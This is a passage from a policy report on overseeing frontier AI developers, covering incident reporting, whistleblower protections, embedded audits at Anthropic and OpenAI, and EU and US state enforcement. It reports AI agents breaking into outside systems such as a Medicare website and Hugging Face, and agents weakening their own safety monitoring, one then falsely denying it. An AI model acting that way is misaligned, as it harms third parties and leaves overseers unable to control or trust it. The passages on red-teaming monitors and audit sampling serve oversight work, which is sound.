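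The government also plans an AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that do not notify it "rapidly" or that refuse independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a possible new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Hacking offences usually depend on a person's intent, so they are hard to apply when an AI agent chose the method itself. The proposed offence would instead depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

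None of this is law yet, but the government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. Officials must still set a time limit for reporting "rapidly" and decide which incidents are too minor to report. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough skilled people to test models and investigate incidents. The September email is a reason to take that question seriously, since a faster report would still have gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

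### What voluntary disclosure leaves out

OpenAI has disclosed more than the law requires. By October 16 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On October 20 it described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company had no satisfying explanation. Deceiving the developer is close to the fourth kind of incident on California's list, but the company would have to report it only if the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

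These accounts are valuable because they describe failures that outsiders could not have discovered. They let other developers check for the same problem and gave concrete cases to governments, which had mostly relied on hypothetical ones.

The published cases do not show how common the problem is. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. This does not conflict with the number of published cases, because one case can affect several organisations, but it means that the list of cases gives little idea of how many victims there were. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many runs OpenAI had searched and how reliably its search found misbehaviour. The search was still under way in October. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 specialised chips to go through about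 50 petabytes of data.

The company also chooses what to publish and when. It may reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker, but it can use the same discretion to hide something embarrassing. A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes what it finds looks worse than a competitor that does neither. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. Outsiders cannot tell whether that reflects better-behaved models or a less thorough search unless someone independent can examine the records. The assessors that both companies have now let in may be able to do so.

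### Whistleblowers as a second channel

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about it.

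The law makes retaliation fairly hard to defend in court. A dismissed employee has to show only that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The main weakness of these protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found evidence of a cover-up would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but is less helpful when the conduct is dangerous but legal. The definition also mentions only employees, though AI companies use many contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed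 eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

The EU's protection covers more people, including contractors and former staff. Its Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations since August 2, 2026, and the AI Office runs an online tool for anonymous reports. But the directive protects reports of violations of the law, so in the EU, as in California, the reporting duties partly determine what a whistleblower can safely disclose. If the Medicare breach was not reportable, an OpenAI employee who revealed it in August could not have relied on the company's failure to report it as grounds for protection.

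### The cost to privacy and confidentiality

Closer monitoring means companies keep and examine more of what people type. Users ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble and their marriages, and businesses paste in contracts and unreleased code. Stored conversations can leak, and courts can order a company to hand them over. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, will buy a service only if the provider deletes their data quickly.

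Deleting logs quickly makes it harder to find incidents later. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach about eight weeks after it happened, and a company that erased its logs after 30 days would have had no logs of it left to search. One compromise is to delete conversations quickly but keep a record of an agent's actions on outside systems, such as the addresses it contacted and the commands it ran. That record would have been enough to find this breach. It contains less about the user than the conversations do, though the addresses an agent visits can still be revealing.

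The conflict is much weaker for a company's internal training and testing, which may not involve any customer conversations. The strictest monitoring can therefore start there, which is also where the Medicare breach happened.

Companies worry that officials or the public will use their reports to government against them. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Australia's 2024 cybersecurity reforms included a "limited use" obligation, which the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25* describes as restricting how officials may share what companies tell the national cybersecurity coordinator. Such protections probably encourage companies to report early, but they also prevent outsiders from checking whether the authority acted on the reports. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but only with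 anonymised and combined figures.

### Finding incidents that nobody reported

An authority that receives few reports cannot tell from that alone whether companies are having few incidents or hiding them. It can estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two independent lists. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, while victims and security researchers report 30, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. Developers reported 12 of the 30 incidents that others reported, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. The two lists contain 58 different incidents between them, which leaves about 42 that nobody reported.

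Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake. It works less well for incidents, because dramatic ones are likely to appear on both lists and less noticeable ones on neither, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. The comparison also fails if victims hear about most incidents from the developer, as Services Australia did. An authority could get more independent evidence by setting up decoy websites that record every intrusion and checking whether developers report their agents' break-ins.

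Late reporting is easier to detect because an auditor can compare the date when staff first recorded an incident with the date of the report. The Australian National Audit Office did this for data breaches at Services Australia. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency reported 117 of 165 breaches, or 71%, at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. An AI regulator could run the same check if developers had to keep dated records of suspected incidents, including those they decided not to report.

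A lack of reports can also mean that the definition of an incident is too narrow. If California's first annual summary shows no critical safety incidents in a year when OpenAI warned more than 100 organisations about its agents, companies may still have reported everything the law required.

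## Auditing AI companies from inside and outside

An AI safety audit lets an independent auditor examine a company's records, including records of incidents it did not report. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House to bring in outside auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since given assessors access on quite different terms.

### What an audit checks

Pre-release testers study what one model can do and how often its safeguards fail. Auditors study the company that builds and runs it. In *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, a proposal that would make audits compulsory, an auditor reviews whether a developer obeys the law and whether its safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. In practice that involves four kinds of work:

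- The auditor checks whether staff follow the company's stated procedures. If the safety plan requires a test before employees start using a new model, the auditor compares the date of the test with the date of first use.
- The auditor reruns some of the company's tests and looks for bad results missing from the published account.
- The auditor examines security, including who can copy the weights and whether experimental agents can reach the internet.
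- The auditor searches records of what models did inside the company, and checks whether the company's own monitoring caught any misbehaviour.

Testing only the finished model misses many risks, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test shortly before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs.

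METR, the nonprofit testing organisation, has already done some of this work. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found previously unknown weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had found several at Anthropic earlier in the year.

An auditor can also check a monitor's coverage by sampling. Suppose a company claims that its monitor logs every internal run of its agents. The auditor picks 300 runs at random from the records of what the company's chips were doing, then looks for each one in the monitor's log. If all 300 are there, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of runs. Sampling from the monitor's own log would not reveal any gaps, because missed runs would not be in it. The auditor therefore needs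 access to systems outside the safety team's control, not just documents chosen by the company.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord has four layers, as Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it:

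1. The company puts technical safety controls on its frontier models.
2. An internal team monitors the models.
3. An independent outside auditor examines them.
4. The company's board oversees the whole arrangement.

Each layer of oversight can catch failures in the ones before it. A safety control may fail without anyone noticing, as when OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, so somebody has to check the controls. The internal audit team knows the systems best but works for managers who want to release products. An outside auditor risks less by reporting problems, and the board can order managers to act on the findings.

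The accord is voluntary. Although it is described as "morally binding", it has no legal force, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force works with the companies on carrying out the accord. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, with Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson as vice chairs. It had formally adopted a charter by October 15, Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The original accord had no dates. On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on five, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed from the White House's statement:

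| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

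The roadmap will cover areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).

The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but, as Stan notes, none for the auditor to finish. None of the five commitments is to publish the auditor's findings. The deadlines also let a company hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check, so the audit may have to start from the company's existing safety plan. If the board committee first meets in January, an auditor hired on December 31 will have had at most a month to work, and the committee will probably have to rely mainly on the internal team's account.

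The promises may still have legal consequences. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these are consistent with what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company that announces a thorough audit and then allows a superficial one could face questions from any of them.

### METR at Anthropic

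Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The company announced on October 15 that six METR staff had started work on those terms. They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues.

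METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers about the redactions and say whether it considers them justified.

These are much better terms than METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report for METR. The reviewers saw only the internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

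Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture less clearly meets this standard than METR does, because Accenture formed a business partnership with Anthropic in 2025.

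### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-level access on September 12. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect it.
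- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, helps OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

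| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each of Transluce's embedded staff |
| Who pays | METR takes no fee, but Anthropic gives it free use of its models | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and equipment |
| What the assessor may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Models, data and documents selected for each assessment |
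| What it may publish | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Reports on the agreed subject, but nothing from Transluce about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the company may redact or delay | Information in set categories | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and many records of earlier training and test runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

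The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious gap. OpenAI never meant to release the model that broke into the Medicare website. If Transluce found another model like it, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings and can also hear disputes over access.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It says it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. OpenAI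 may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding makes the company look bad.

OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. But he and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both found the pilots fall well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilots because the four organisations are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

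Companies have a legitimate reason to limit assessors' access, because every assessor's laptop gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive.

### The first report from inside Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty was large, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure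 nearer 1.3 or 3.

Readers could check little of this for themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact anything non-public from this report, whereas the October announcement limited redactions to set categories. METR had begun its work two months before that announcement.

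METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also freely shared its main conclusions about risk. The earlier review had no redactions, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it, but its reviewers had seen far less. Heavy redaction is partly a result of better access, because an assessor who sees more finds more that the company wants to keep secret.

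The access revealed uncertainty that Anthropic had not made public. In August, the company had stated that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's private report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

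METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A pre-release test could not have settled whether they had, because the answer depended on how Anthropic was using AI in its research.

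### How to judge an audit announced by the deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI can point to their existing arrangements, so the December 31 deadline matters most for Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. A reader who sees a new announcement can look first for a statement of the terms under AEF-1, a standard on assessors' independence, access and transparency. METR helped to develop it, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI. If there is no such statement, the answers to these questions give a fair idea of what the audit is worth:

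| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company dismiss the auditor? | Only for stated reasons, which the auditor may publish | At any time, without explanation |
| Who pays? | Donors, a government or a common fund | The company, which also buys other services from the auditor |
| What does the audit cover? | Training, internal use, security and procedures | One finished model |
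| Can the auditor ask for more? | Yes, and it publishes any refusals | No, the company selects the material |
| What can the company remove? | Information in narrow categories, with each cut marked | Anything, without telling readers |
| Who receives the full report? | An independent board committee or an authority | The managers responsible for the model |
| When will the public see it? | By a fixed date | When the company decides |

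Suppose a company announces on December 30 that it has hired a large consultancy for "a comprehensive review of our flagship model", with a summary to follow. The company has met the deadline, but the announcement covers only one finished model, gives no date and leaves the company to write the summary. If the consultancy also sells the company's products, it has a reason to keep the company happy. Such an audit could still produce useful findings, but the public would have little reason to rely on a clean result.

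Neither existing arrangement is strong on every point. Anthropic's is stronger on access and redaction, but Transluce's full report will go to an independent board committee. Good terms also achieve little if the assessors lack skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

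### Practice for a future law, or examiners of the companies' choosing

Supporters of starting with voluntary audits can point out that nobody yet knows how to do them well. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the audits in a proposed federal framework would rely on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to develop. A law that required audits immediately could produce a lot of paperwork and few findings. The pilots let assessors learn what access they need and give lawmakers terms they can copy. The White House has been considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

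Assessors have also gained rights quickly without a law. METR's new terms at Anthropic removed the veto, and Altman made his promise in response to Amodei's. But rivalry did not produce equal terms. OpenAI offered less than Altman, its chief executive, had promised, and the accord gives nobody the power to enforce his promise.

Critics object that companies are choosing their own examiners. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges pointed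 out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. The comparison fits the examiners' access but not their authority, because a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot remove them. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

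METR is less financially dependent on the companies it audits than most auditors are. It is funded by donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Losing access to Anthropic would hurt its research but not its income. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic about the company's own warning threshold, which counts in its favour. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks its role looks much like contract work.

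The critics are right about the structure, even if METR has behaved independently within it. A company that disliked a report could decline to renew the arrangement, and the next assessor would know why. Lawmakers could copy the better terms on access and publication almost unchanged, but they would have to prevent the company from choosing its auditor, or at least from dismissing one. The draft Great American AI Act would require auditors to have a licence. That could keep out unqualified firms, but developers could still pick the most lenient licence holder if the choice were left to them.

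## Enforcing binding laws in Europe and the United States

A company cannot dismiss an authority that enforces a law, as it can an auditor when a contract ends. The EU, California and New York have all passed binding laws on frontier models. The EU's law goes furthest because officials can demand access to a model and require its developer to withdraw it. The state laws mainly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, and federal policymakers are debating whether to override them.

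### The European Commission's powers, article by article

The AI Act gives the Commission five main powers over providers of general-purpose models, which it uses through the AI Office:

1. It can request information. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, this covers the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep and anything else needed to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incomplete or misleading answers.
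2. It can evaluate the model. Article 92 allows this when the information is not enough to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.
3. It can request corrective measures. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to meet its basic duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
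4. It can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the same article.
5. It can impose a fine. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even to have a model withdrawn, the Commission must ask the provider to do it. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, but these articles do not let officials switch off a model themselves. It can also settle a case by accepting a provider's commitments to reduce a systemic risk and making them binding.

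Procedural rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give it broad powers to evaluate models. It can demand a model's weights, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators tried. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert but does not choose one, whereas OpenAI chooses its current assessors.

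Under the same rules, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. To order them, the Commission needs only initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

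### What began on August 2, 2026

Providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, when all five of its powers began. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring, and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The package did not postpone enforcement against providers of general-purpose models.

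According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also enforces the rules on transparency and prohibited practices when one company provides both an AI system and its underlying model, and when a system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other systems.

### What the AI Office has done so far

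The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice", and uses its formal powers when talks are not enough. It held such talks with providers for a year before those powers began.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de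 sécurité* also reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond.

The Commission took a harder tone after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described it as new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

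In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The two cases were the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

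The Commission later asked both companies for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about evidence that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in Constantin's report argue that this exemption covers the companies' tests. The Commission could respond by citing Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. It could also point out that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which arguably includes tests in which an agent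 reaches other people's computers. Neither argument clearly applies to an experimental model that a company never intends to release, such as the one that broke into the Medicare website.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission could still ask how a company protects the models it already sells, but it could not punish the company for an accident in a laboratory. The requests are useful either way, because the answers should show which facts the companies are willing to put in writing when a misleading reply can lead to a fine.

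### What signing the code of practice changes

The EU's code of practice turns the AI Act's broad duties into specific commitments. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code. Meta refused in 2025, arguing that it went beyond the Act.

A signatory can point to the code to show how it complies. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission promises signatories more trust in its guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests and will need to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

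OpenAI and Anthropic have found that signing the code does not protect a company from investigation. Signing can even make a breach easier to prove, because the code's fixed reporting deadlines are harder to dispute than the Act's own wording. The AI Office therefore has good reason to treat signatories visibly better than non-signatories such as Meta. If Meta receives no more scrutiny than competitors that signed, they gain little from having made commitments that officials can check.

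### What California and New York can enforce

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must include a summary of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An early version of the bill would have made those assessments public, but according to the California Assembly analysis, the final version keeps them confidential.

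Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) lists four breaches that can lead to a penalty: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework. A false statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The penalties apply only to large developers, with a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

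Because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. To prevent such disputes, a state would need the power to set minimum contents for frameworks, which SB 53 does not provide.

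New York's RAISE Act requires similar documents but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. This could let New York correct a vague requirement without a new statute. California legislators removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General update the definitions in their state's law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

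The New York Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law as first signed allowed $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment lowered these limits, which Morrison Foerster explains brought them closer to California's. California's maximum had fallen from $10 million to $1 million while its bill was before the legislature.

### The largest fine for a company with $30 billion in revenue

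A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $82 million a day, or $57,000 a minute. The table compares the largest fines it could face with that revenue.

| Law | Largest fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $900 million | 3% | 11 days |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 18 minutes |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.003% | 18 minutes |
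| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |

California would have to prove 900 separate violations to fine the company as much as the EU could. Even the $30 million penalty that New York first proposed is less than the company earns in nine hours.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose that skipping a promised safety test would let the company launch a month earlier and make an extra $50 million, and that it has a one in ten chance of being caught and fined. The fine would have to be more than $500 million to deter it. The EU could impose a fine that large, although the amount must be proportionate to the breach. A $1 million fine would add an expected cost of only $100,000.

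Small fines can still work for duties that are cheap to perform. Writing an incident report costs far less than $1 million, and a lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and might force the company to hand over internal documents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore give companies a fair reason to file their paperwork, but little financial reason to delay a profitable model. The states depend on companies' concern for their reputations to motivate such a delay.

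The EU's maximum fine can be a larger share of turnover for small companies because it never falls below €15 million, which is more than 3% of turnover for any company below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could in theory lose 30% of it, so the Commission's duty to act proportionately matters most for the smallest providers.

### The dispute over federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal one. A president cannot do so by executive order, so President Trump's order of December 2025 relied on lawsuits and threats to states' broadband funding, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. Governor Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act later that month.

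The order could not override state AI laws, so in March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to set a national standard that would override those the administration considered unduly burdensome. The White House argued that states should not regulate the development of AI because it is an interstate activity. States would keep general laws, such as those against fraud, and could decide how their own agencies used AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI.

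The draft Great American AI Act would suspend some state AI laws and, in exchange, require developers to report incidents and undergo audits by licensed auditors. The federal government does not currently impose binding duties of this kind.

Congress has not passed the draft. Any bill it does not pass before its term ends on January 3, 2027 must start again in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, according to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They will probably be less willing to override state laws without strong federal duties in return.

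The case for a single national rule is partly practical. A developer releases the same model in every state, and 50 definitions of an incident would take up lawyers' time without making the model safer. The federal government also has classified intelligence, the NSA's testers and relations with foreign governments, none of which a state can match. California accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, which stops its cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models.

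The patchwork is less of a problem so far than this argument suggests. New York rewrote its law to match California's definitions and set similar fines. The two states' deadlines for reporting incidents still differ, but a company can usually satisfy both by meeting the shorter one. The problem would grow if many more states passed laws with different definitions, as the Reason Foundation fears.

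Supporters of state action point out that the states have acted and Congress has not. State laws also let legislators compare approaches. After a few years, for example, they could see whether New York's rule-making office gets better information from developers than California does. Companies that dislike state laws also have a reason to negotiate over a federal one, and they would lose that reason if Congress suspended the state laws first.

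The timing of a federal law therefore matters as much as its content. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that compulsory audits could take years to start. If Congress suspended SB 53 and the RAISE Act as soon as it passed a federal law, developers could go those years without state duties or a working federal audit. A better bill would keep the state laws in force until the federal authority was receiving reports and the first auditors had started work.

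### Signs of weak enforcement

Companies may comply to avoid a regulator's stronger powers, so leaving those powers unused is not necessarily a sign of weakness. The AI Office's public actions against frontier developers have so far been requests for information, the mildest of its powers. An open letter described by Uuk urges EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not go further. A better sign of weak enforcement would be a deadline that passes without consequences, or a second and third round of questions on the same subject with no evaluation.

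Fines are likely to come slowly, judging by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect for the largest platforms, but took two years to impose its first fine, of €120 million in December 2025. If a case against an AI developer took as long, the company would probably have replaced the model several times before paying. The emergency measures and binding commitments are therefore likely to affect how a company treats its current model more than fines would.

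Enforcing these laws requires technical staff. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

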